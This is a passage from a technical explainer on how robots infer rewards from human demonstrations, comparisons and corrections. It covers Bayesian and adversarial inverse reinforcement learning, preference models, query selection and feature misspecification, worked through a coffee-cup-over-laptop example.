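| Three detours | 88% |
| Two detours and one direct trip | 49% |

A single direct trip cancels the evidence from two detours, because a careful owner would rarely go direct. The long detour would have counted as much as the ordinary one, since the two owners disagree only about the direct path. The second detour counts fully only if the owner chose afresh. If they were repeating the first trip out of habit, 79 per cent overstates what the robot has learned.

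Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the robot gets the highest expected return by planning with the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of a careful owner, the average penalty is 2p per second above the laptop, and the detour is better whenever p is above 30 per cent. The robot would already take the detour at even odds, so the demonstrations made it more confident but didn't change what it should do.

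With two candidate rewards, the robot can calculate their probabilities directly. When every state has its own reward, it has to sample, taking small random steps through the space of rewards and keeping or rejecting each according to its probability. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler keeps track of the best policy and updates it only when a step makes it suboptimal. Even so, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the basic method solves a planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times. Ng and Russell's method is a special case that finds the single most probable reward under a prior favouring rewards near zero. That reward can be a poor summary when several separate groups of rewards fit well.

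### Neural networks and adversarial training

When nobody can list the features, a neural network can compute the reward from the state directly. A full solve after each change to the network would then take far too long. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way round this, which is to train the reward and the policy in alternation:

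1. Run the current policy and collect its behaviour.
2. Change the reward network slightly, so that it scores the demonstrations higher and the policy's own behaviour lower.
3. Improve the policy for a few steps on the new reward, and repeat.

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the policy produces behavior, and the reward network learns to tell it from the person's demonstrations. The policy learns faster than the reward so that it stays close to the policy that training it fully on the current reward would produce. If it falls behind, the reward network may learn to correct for the policy's errors instead of learning what the person wanted.

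Step 1 needs the real robot, a simulator or a world model. If it uses a world model, forecast errors can greatly reduce the robot's return. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the robot's return and the expert's. In their bound, the term for policy errors scales with 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and the term for world-model errors scales with the square of that factor. At γ = 0.99, the factors are 100 and 10,000.

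### When it is worth more than copying

Abbeel and Ng compared feature matching with copying on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The copying learner took the expert's action in any square where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. Feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying needed far more. But feature matching had two advantages here that a robot in a kitchen lacks: the expert was maximising a weighted sum of the given features, and the learner knew exactly how the grid worked.

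| Method | Computing cost | Prefer it to copying when |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear programme | One programme, given the whole policy | The aim is to explain behaviour in a small, fully known environment |
| Feature matching | One full solve per round | Demonstrations are few, the features are good and the environment will stay the same |
| Maximum entropy | A backward and a forward pass per adjustment | People behave inconsistently, or the robot needs to forecast them |
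| Bayesian inference | Up to thousands of solves | The problem is small and acting on a wrong reward would be costly |
| Neural and adversarial | A few policy updates per reward update | Nobody can list the features, and a good simulator exists |

### Why the answer is not unique

More demonstrations do not always help, because some rewards produce identical behaviour. The simplest case is a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Assuming the person is noisily rational rules out this case, since such a person would choose at random under a constant reward, and real demonstrations are seldom random. A single detour is not enough to rule it out, however, because a person choosing at random would take the detour a third of the time, slightly more often than the indifferent owner does. Even with this assumption, adding the same constant to all three returns in the coffee example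 still leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

*Potential-based shaping* hides larger differences. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add this to the reward for each step:

> γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Along a trajectory, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials at the two ends remain. If Φ is 5 on the far half of the table and 0 on the near half, with no discounting, every trip across the table gains 5 points on crossing the middle, whichever path it takes. The bonus therefore wouldn't change any owner's choice, and no demonstration could reveal it.

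The bonus becomes dangerous if the robot stores it as a reward for an action. Suppose it has learned that pushing forward at the middle of the table is worth 5. This is harmless as long as every push crosses the middle. But if the arm gets stuck there, each further push earns another 5, so the robot can collect more reward by continuing to push.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much freedom remains when the robot knows a noisily rational person's policy perfectly. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for rewards that may change over time. At a single moment, with β = 1, it reads:

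> reward(state, action) = log P(action in that state) + ν(state) − γ × expected ν(next state)

Here ν can be any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives exactly one reward that explains the behaviour, and ν is that reward's value function. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, unlimited demonstrations would determine 300 of the 400 dimensions of the reward and leave the other 100 free.

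Real demonstrations are limited, which leaves further gaps in what the robot can infer. If no demonstration came near a phone, a reward that penalises carrying coffee over phones fits the data exactly as well as one that doesn't. The robot also can't tell these rewards apart if it has no feature for phones.

### Changing the environment, or assuming more

The part of the reward that demonstrations leave undetermined depends on how actions lead to states, so demonstrations in a different environment can help determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

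If a reliable owner takes the 1.6-metre detour, the robot learns only that their penalty for a second above the laptop is greater than 0.6 metres of extra travel. If clutter lengthens the only detour to 2.4 metres and they still take it, the penalty is above 1.4 metres. If they go straight across when the detour is 3.5 metres, it is below 2.5 metres. The robot learns more from these two rearrangements of the table than it would from a hundred repetitions of the first trip.

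Extra assumptions can partly serve the same purpose. Shehab and colleagues consider people whose aims change partway through a task, and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends one constant reward backwards for as long as that reward can explain the behaviour, then starts another. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. The engineer has to judge whether the person's aims really changed so rarely.

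### Choosing well among rewards that all fit

Skalse and colleagues (2023) asked whether all the rewards that fit the evidence would serve equally well in the intended use, a more practical question than whether the evidence singles out one reward. A hidden shaping bonus does not matter for planning at the same table with the same arm, but may matter for another arm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test is all-or-nothing, even though a small difference between rewards might have almost no effect. They also point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one.

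Their alternative is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. If the robot cannot tell the careful owner from the indifferent one, the losses are as follows.

| Path | Loss if careful | Loss if indifferent | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long detour | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The robot takes the detour and could lose up to 0.6 because of the missing information. If that loss is too large, it needs more evidence before it acts. Taking the direct path at random on 30 per cent of trips would lower the worst expected loss to 0.42, but few owners would accept the risk to their laptop.

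When a robot must output a reward instead of a path, the answer with the smallest worst-case error may match nobody's reward. If one owner's penalty is 0 and another's is 2, that answer is 1. Minimizing the worst case suits a robot with no sensible prior. A robot with a sensible prior can use it to give little weight to nearly impossible cases. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, has guarantees on the data and computing time it needs, but it applies only to estimating how much better one policy is than another.

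### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything so far assumes the robot has the right model of how people act on what they want. It cannot learn that model from the same demonstrations without further assumptions. An owner who hates coffee near the laptop and chooses well behaves exactly like one who loves it there and always chooses badly, because reversing the signs of both β and the return leaves the formula unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work that followed. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that a wrong model of the person almost always leads to a wrong reward. However, assuming noisy rationality still yields the right optimal behaviour in the long run if the person takes the best actions most often. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that when actions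 are continuous, as with a robot arm, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

The coffee example shows this simply. Suppose an owner's true penalty is 14 per second, so that by the formula they would take the direct path about once in a million trips, but their hand slips on the controls once in a hundred trips and sends the arm straight across. With the true penalty, the robot's model would be wrong about the probability of the direct path by only one percentage point. But because the model doesn't account for slips, the robot fits a penalty of 4.8. At this table the error is harmless, because the detour is better under both penalties. If the only way round were 8 metres longer, the robot would carry the cup over the laptop, while the owner would still choose to go around.

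Two remedies add information about the person. Wei and colleagues infer the expert's beliefs about the environment together with the reward, since someone may take a detour only because they wrongly think the cup leaks. High rewards and over-optimistic beliefs can explain the same action, so the method needs a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. Schwarzer and colleagues use no model of the person. They train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using behaviour recorded under known rewards. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. However, data with known rewards must be collected first, and the people the network is later used with must behave like those in the training data.

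### Asking for the right demonstration

A robot can also choose which demonstration to request. If every path between the cup and its destination avoids the laptop, a demonstration provides no information about whether the owner is careful. If the laptop is in the way, one demonstration provides on average 0.14 bits at β = 1 and 0.85 bits at β = 5, out of the one bit needed to determine whether the owner is careful.

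Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state for each demonstration to learn a policy that is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Their method samples many reward functions from the posterior and checks, under each one, whether the robot's current choice in every state is right, nearly right or wrong. It then simulates demonstrations from each possible start and requests one from the start expected to reveal most about which choices are right. It therefore does not request demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that would not change the robot's choice.

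An earlier method requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, but a person is also unpredictable when all the options are equally good. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave, so every action there has the same result. The earlier method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Bajgar and colleagues' method found an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 random versions of the grid. On another grid, an older method that requests demonstrations where the current policy risks the largest loss did about as well as theirs.

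They also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests, the first such result for experts who make mistakes. The limit is extremely loose, exceeding a trillion for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. On a 10-by-10 grid with β = 4, a variant that gives more weight to the states the robot will visit reached that standard within 50 requests, each for a single action. These experts were simulated and followed the noisily rational formula with a β that the robot knew.

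## Inferring a reward from comparisons and choosing what to ask

Learning from comparisons lets a robot skip the slowest step of inverse reinforcement learning, which is working out how someone pursuing each guessed reward would behave. The robot only has to add up the guessed reward along each of the two trajectories the person compared and check whether the preferred one has the higher total.

### From a choice to a loss

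When the choice set is two trajectories, A and B, the noisily rational formula has two terms in its denominator. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β × return of A) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (return of A − return of B)))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in return between the two trajectories. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either. At β = 1, a difference of 1.4 means the person has an 80 per cent chance of picking the better one. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

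The robot looks for the reward that makes the person's answers most probable. Multiplying many probabilities gives tiny numbers, so programs add up their logarithms instead and reverse the sign. The result is the *cross-entropy loss*:

> loss = −(sum over all comparisons of log P(the answer the person gave))

Suppose the owner in the coffee example prefers the detour to the direct path. The careful reward gives this answer a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22, while the indifferent reward gives it 0.35, for a loss of 1.04. If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, these probabilities give the 69 per cent chance of a careful owner found earlier.

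A neural network's weights have too many possible settings for the robot to compare one by one, so the robot changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. An answer that the network predicted with 99 per cent confidence hardly changes the weights, while a surprising answer changes them a lot.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train policies for simulated robots and Atari games. Their program ran four steps in a loop:

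1. The policy acts, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The program shows a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

If the person answers "equal", each clip gets half a vote, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the program shifts and scales the rewards to a fixed average and spread.

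In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in return grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore changed the formula to include a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so a single mistake can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

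Most of the people answering were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task, and they took three to five seconds per question. Policies trained with 700 answers came close to those trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, people's answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as answers computed from the true reward, although each result with people came from a single run. The seven Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 answers from people, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert.

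The method also worked without an existing reward function. The researchers used 900 answers, given in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

When the program asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that no earlier comparison covered, so people need to keep answering questions while it learns.

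### Getting by with fewer answers

An untrained policy mostly twitches, and comparing two clips of twitching teaches the robot very little. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore has the policy explore before anyone compares clips. During exploration, the policy is rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

PEBBLE's second change was to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used a type of reinforcement learning that discards experience after each update, partly because stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps all its experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

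PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 answers from a program that knew that reward. A version of the 2017 method did not reach the equivalent standard with 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers taught a backflip by answering 50 questions themselves, and they taught a simulated walker to use both legs by answering another 200. A policy trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg.

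These savings are in human time. The policies still practised at length in a simulator, which a real arm cannot do as cheaply. (A robot can also show people clips predicted by a learned simulator instead of real attempts.)

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Comparisons can also make bad demonstrations useful. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a robot that learns from a clumsy person tends to be clumsy too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead has the person rank the demonstrations from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward under which higher-ranked demonstrations earn more.

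In the coffee example, suppose the owner gives only two demonstrations, the direct path and the long detour, and ranks the long detour higher. At β = 1, this ranking raises the probability that the owner is careful from 50 to 77 per cent. The robot then plans with what it has learned and takes the ordinary detour, which nobody demonstrated. For a careful owner, the ordinary detour has a return of −1.6, compared with −2.4 for the long detour, the better of the two demonstrations.

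A dozen ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs to compare, too few to train a large network. T-REX cuts the demonstrations into short snippets and gives each snippet the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain a good moment, but there are thousands of them. For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained the reward on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets, drawn from as few as 9 or 12 demonstrations. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

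T-REX also worked when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a learner made them, on the assumption that later ones were better. But the method relies on the trend continuing. If every better demonstration was also faster, we can't tell from the ranking whether the person wanted speed or something that coincided with it.

### Starting from demonstrations

A robot can learn from demonstrations first and then from comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called DemPref, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The robot applies the noisily rational formula to a few demonstrations and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the comparisons. It then uses the comparisons to resolve what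 the demonstrations left ambiguous.

After two demonstrated detours, the probability that the owner is careful is 79 per cent. If the owner then prefers the detour to the direct path in one comparison, it rises to 89 per cent. In numerical experiments, Palan and colleagues found that DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard method that chose its comparisons without demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found that using demonstrations before comparisons suits only people who demonstrate fairly reliably.

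Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined comparisons and demonstrations using neural networks. Their policy first imitates the demonstrations, then improves using a reward model trained on both. Metz and colleagues applied the comparison loss to demonstrations by treating each one as preferred to a random trajectory.

### Choosing which pair to show

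Since each answer carries at most one bit, the choice of question matters. In 2017 Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed picking the pair that removes the most *volume*, or total weight, from the set of candidate rewards. After each answer, the robot multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. It compares pairs by how much weight the less helpful answer would remove, and asks about the pair that would remove the most.

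This rule has a flaw, which shows up in the coffee example at β = 1 with even odds.

| Pair shown | Careful owner picks the first | Indifferent owner picks the first | Weight removed, at least | Average information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, direct path | 80% | 35% | 42% | 0.15 bits |
| Long detour, direct path | 65% | 20% | 42% | 0.15 bits |
| Detour, long detour | 69% | 69% | 31% | 0 bits |
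| Detour, exact copy of it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Comparing the two detours doesn't change the robot's beliefs, because both candidate owners would give the same answer. Comparing a detour with a copy of itself doesn't change them either, even though it removes the most weight. Each candidate loses half its weight whatever the person answers, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

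Bıyık, Palan and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Asking Easy Questions* (2020) and recommended *information gain* instead:

> information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward

The first term favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and the second penalises questions the person would find hard to answer. For the exact copy, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. At β = 5, the first pair in the table has a gain of 0.86 bits.

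Useless pairs are often the easiest to generate. A robot that makes small random changes to its usual path will produce near-copies. If it already avoids the laptop, all of its paths will be detours. To learn whether its owner is careful, the robot has to show a path over the laptop, preferably in simulation or with an empty cup.

### Does choosing the question help in practice?

Information gain can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic when there are only two candidate rewards. When the reward is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, nobody can list all the settings that fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than asking at random. PEBBLE by default picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50,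 a rule that would also choose to compare a trajectory with an exact copy of itself. Lee and colleagues found that both this rule and disagreement beat random questions on a four-legged walker but made no difference on two simpler robots.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried to estimate the network's uncertainty better. Their method has four steps:

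1. Train the network briefly on eight answered questions, and record how its weights move.
2. Find the 200 directions that account for most of this movement, and from then on change the weights only along them.
3. After each answer, update a bell-shaped probability distribution over these 200 numbers with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects.
4. Draw 100 reward models from the distribution, and use them to find the pair with the highest information gain.

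The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, with 60 questions per task and computer-generated answers, some deliberately wrong. The method predicted held-out answers better than three of the four alternatives and about as well as the fourth, which took over 40 times as long to run. The method was also about five times faster than training five separate networks.

With the new method, chosen questions did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Choosing questions helped the five separate networks much more. When Zhou and Biyik used answers that real people had given in an earlier study, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Policies trained on the different reward models also performed about equally well, even though some of the models predicted preferences much better than others.

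So asking random questions is a strong baseline, and anyone who builds a cleverer method for choosing questions should compare it with random choice. Choosing carefully makes most sense when the candidate rewards are few and explicit, as in the coffee example, because the robot can then calculate which questions are useless.

### Reward or regret

The Bradley-Terry loss assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people compare *regret*, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done from where it started.

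Suppose a careful owner watches two clips. In one, the arm moves 0.5 metres along the direct path and stops just before the laptop. In the other, it moves 0.5 metres along the detour. Each clip earns −0.5, so the summed-reward model predicts that the owner is equally likely to prefer either. But after the first clip, the arm's best option is to go back and take the detour, for a total of −2.6 instead of −1.6, so that clip has a regret of 1.0, while the second has a regret of zero. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that the owner will prefer the second clip 73 per cent of the time, which seems closer to how people would answer.

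Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected preferences from people watching a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. Christiano and colleagues observed something consistent with this in a racing game, where their contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, although the game gave points only for overtaking.

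If people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by summed reward, it will conclude that moving towards the laptop is bad in itself. This does no harm while the table setup stays the same, and may even speed up learning. But after someone moves the laptop, the robot may still avoid an empty stretch of table. A practical drawback of the regret model is that calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return from each state, which brings back the planning problem that comparisons had removed.

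*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by not learning a reward. For a noisily rational person, the logarithm of the probability of an action equals the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. This rearranges the identity from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in the previous section. The quantity is also the negative of the action's regret. The method therefore replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry loss with the sum of the policy's log-probabilities, and trains the policy directly on people's answers.

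This avoids both the reward model and reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler. But a planner then has no separate reward for scoring its forecasts, so the approach suits a robot that will keep doing the same task in much the same setting.

### Asking about several qualities

If one robot plates a slice of toast with its gripper fingers and another uses a spatula but drops the toast, it is hard to say which attempt was better overall, and people will disagree. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead ask annotators which attempt was better on each of several qualities, such as speed, hygiene or final placement. Annotators can name the qualities in their own words.

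A single reward model, built on a pretrained vision-language model, takes a video and the name of a quality and outputs a score. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over all the qualities that people judged. The robot's policy then learns to reproduce each recorded attempt when given that attempt's scores as text. The user gets good behaviour by asking for high scores.

The researchers tested this with a real Franka arm on four tasks, with 239 to 325 pairs of attempts per task and 20 trials per method. The table gives success rates. Annotators spent at least as long on the overall preferences as on the separate qualities.

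| Task | Separate qualities | One overall preference | Copying demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method because one overall preference can't record which of three bowls the user will want next time. The gap is still large without that task, with averages of 73 per cent for separate qualities, 39 for one overall preference and 40 for copying.

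The researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for every real task except plating toast, so the results are better evidence for asking about several qualities than for letting people name their own. On the toast task, annotators could name their own qualities, and they used 41 different labels. Each answer also took less time, because annotators gave several after viewing a pair once.

Keeping the qualities separate also let the policy combine them in new ways. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took about 35 per cent less time than one trained on overall preferences. But in another simulated task, a policy trained on overall preferences did nearly as well, succeeding 79 per cent of the time compared with 84 per cent.

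### People who disagree

Separate qualities help when one person has several criteria. When people weigh the criteria differently, pooling their answers can produce a reward that suits nobody. Suppose half the members of a household are careful, with a true laptop penalty of 2 per second, and half are indifferent, with a true penalty of 0. When all of them compare the detour with the direct path, 58 per cent of the answers favour the detour, and the reward that best fits the pooled answers has a penalty of 0.92 per second.

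If only a quarter of the household is careful, the fitted penalty falls to 0.47. The robot then takes the direct path for everyone, and the careful minority loses 1.4 on every trip. Collecting more answers will not fix this, because the robot is fitting one reward to two groups. Zhou and Biyik suggest that this kind of disagreement explains their poor results with answers from a crowd of real people.

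Learning a separate reward for each person avoids the problem but needs many answers from everyone. It also leaves the manufacturer with a separate policy to test for each customer, which is a serious burden for a regulated device such as a powered exoskeleton. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, look for a compromise in which a handful of rewards serves the whole population. Their method works as follows:

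1. Train a network to predict how the robot's state changes, using everyone's trajectories but none of their judgements. This provides features that all the reward models share.
2. Assign each person to whichever of K reward models best predicts their answers.
3. Refit each reward model to the answers of its own group, giving a small weight to everyone else's so that a tiny group doesn't distort it.
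4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train one policy for each reward model.

Users labelled single clips "good" or "bad" instead of choosing between two, but the loss has the same form. Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, each of whom judged 50 or 100 clips. They measured average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30 per cent, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality.

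When the answers contained no errors, the method with three or five reward models scored highest on all three measures for every robot, ahead of both a single shared reward and a separate reward for each user. It mostly stayed ahead when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the answers. Separate rewards did badly because 50 judgements are too few to train a network.

The simulated users all cared about the same three properties of the robot's movement but weighted them differently. Real people may care about properties that others never consider, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people or physical robots. The manufacturer also has to choose the number of groups, and anyone with unusual preferences will still get a policy fitted mostly to other people's answers.

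## Deciding what the learned reward may depend on

A learned reward can depend only on the inputs that engineers give it. Engineers can supply a few named features, such as path length and time above the laptop, and have the robot learn a weight for each. Or they can feed camera images into a neural network and let training determine what matters. A few demonstrations may be enough to learn the weights for a short list of features, but the list may leave out something the owner cares about. A network that takes images can represent almost any preference, so it can also fit coincidences in the training data.

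### Both mistakes in the coffee example

Suppose the robot's only feature is path length, and its careful owner takes the detour on every trip. The detour is neither the shortest path nor the longest, so no weight on length makes it the best choice. The robot will never learn from these trips that the laptop matters.

Suppose the robot uses images instead, and the laptop always sits on the left side of the table. The direct path spends 1 second on the left, all of it above the laptop, and both detours stay on the right. Each path then has the same return whether the penalty is 2 per second above the laptop or 2 per second on the left. "Avoid the laptop" and "avoid the left" therefore stay equally likely after any number of demonstrations.

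One demonstration with the laptop moved separates them. Suppose the laptop is now on the right, where both detours pass over it for a second. If the owner takes the direct path, the probability of "avoid the laptop" rises from 50 to 86 per cent at β = 1, and to 99.9 per cent at β = 5. A short list of features that included the laptop but not the left side would have avoided the problem, provided the engineers were right that sides don't matter.

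### When no available reward explains the person

A robot's *hypothesis space* is the set of candidate rewards it considers. Bayes' rule only compares these candidates with one another, so one can come out well ahead even if they all explain the person's behavior badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore has the robot estimate β together with the reward. If β is low under every candidate, the hypothesis space probably lacks something.

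For the robot that knows only path length, the value of β that best fits the detours is 0.2. Even then, it gives the detour a probability of only 34 per cent, barely more than the third expected from someone choosing at random. A reward that penalises time above the laptop gives the detour 98 per cent at β = 5. (Because β depends on the units of the return, Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights to make the estimates comparable.)

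A low β also makes the robot learn less. One detour raises the probability that the owner is careful to 95 per cent at β = 5, but only to 53 per cent at β = 0.2. The robot could instead stop and ask what the person meant.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct reward. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every candidate reward.

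The method failed when the missing feature coincided with an available one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

A push requires a faster calculation, because the arm is still moving. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its features by the same amount:

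> estimated β = number of joints ÷ (2λ × (effort of the push − effort of the gentlest equivalent push))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, and the owner twists the cup upright, which also lowers it slightly. A much lighter push straight down would have lowered it by the same amount, so β is low and the robot hardly changes its weight on height.

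In a user study, 12 people corrected the cup's height or angle, sometimes with the relevant feature available to the robot and sometimes without it. When the feature was missing, the method brought the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour than learning fully from every push. The two did about equally well when the feature was available.

A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy or that the noisily rational formula describes them badly, and the method cannot distinguish these causes. It should help to first measure β on a practice task with a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did. If someone's β is 5 on the practice task and 0.2 on the real one, a missing feature is a likely explanation. A low β becomes less useful as a warning of missing features as the hypothesis space grows, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit a single demonstration.

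### Teaching a new feature

A low β shows that a feature may be missing but not which one, so a person has to teach it to the robot. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a person can teach it by guiding the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop outwards. The robot trains a network whose output decreases along each movement, then adds that output to its list of features.

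The owner can also change the list by saying what went wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses a language model to edit the list in response to remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

1. *Add.* The language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
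2. *Generalise.* It infers a broader intention and rewrites the feature to cover other electronics, such as phones.
3. *Mask.* It goes through the list and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Language determines which features the reward may depend on, and the robot then learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations using maximum entropy.

FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simulated navigation scenarios, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99, so the separate steps made the results more reliable. On a simulated arm, FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it through a sequence of five corrections, while the alternatives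 got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then watched a simulated arm and typed corrections in their own words to move it towards a preference that the researchers had assigned. They rated FLEX significantly better than the adding-only method at understanding their intent and avoiding side effects, but not significantly easier to use.

FLEX assumes that the language model's common sense matches the owner's. If an owner wants coffee kept away from the laptop but doesn't mind it passing over an old phone, the robot may take needless detours around the phone, at least until demonstrations correct the weights. FLEX also ignores degree. If the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", nothing changes because the feature is already on the list.

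### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when a network receives many raw measurements and must learn which ones matter. For each of three simulated tasks with known rewards, they recorded 324 trajectories from a good policy with varying amounts of random movement. They compared every pair by true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons per task. They fitted a reward network to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and trained a policy on the learned reward.

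| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

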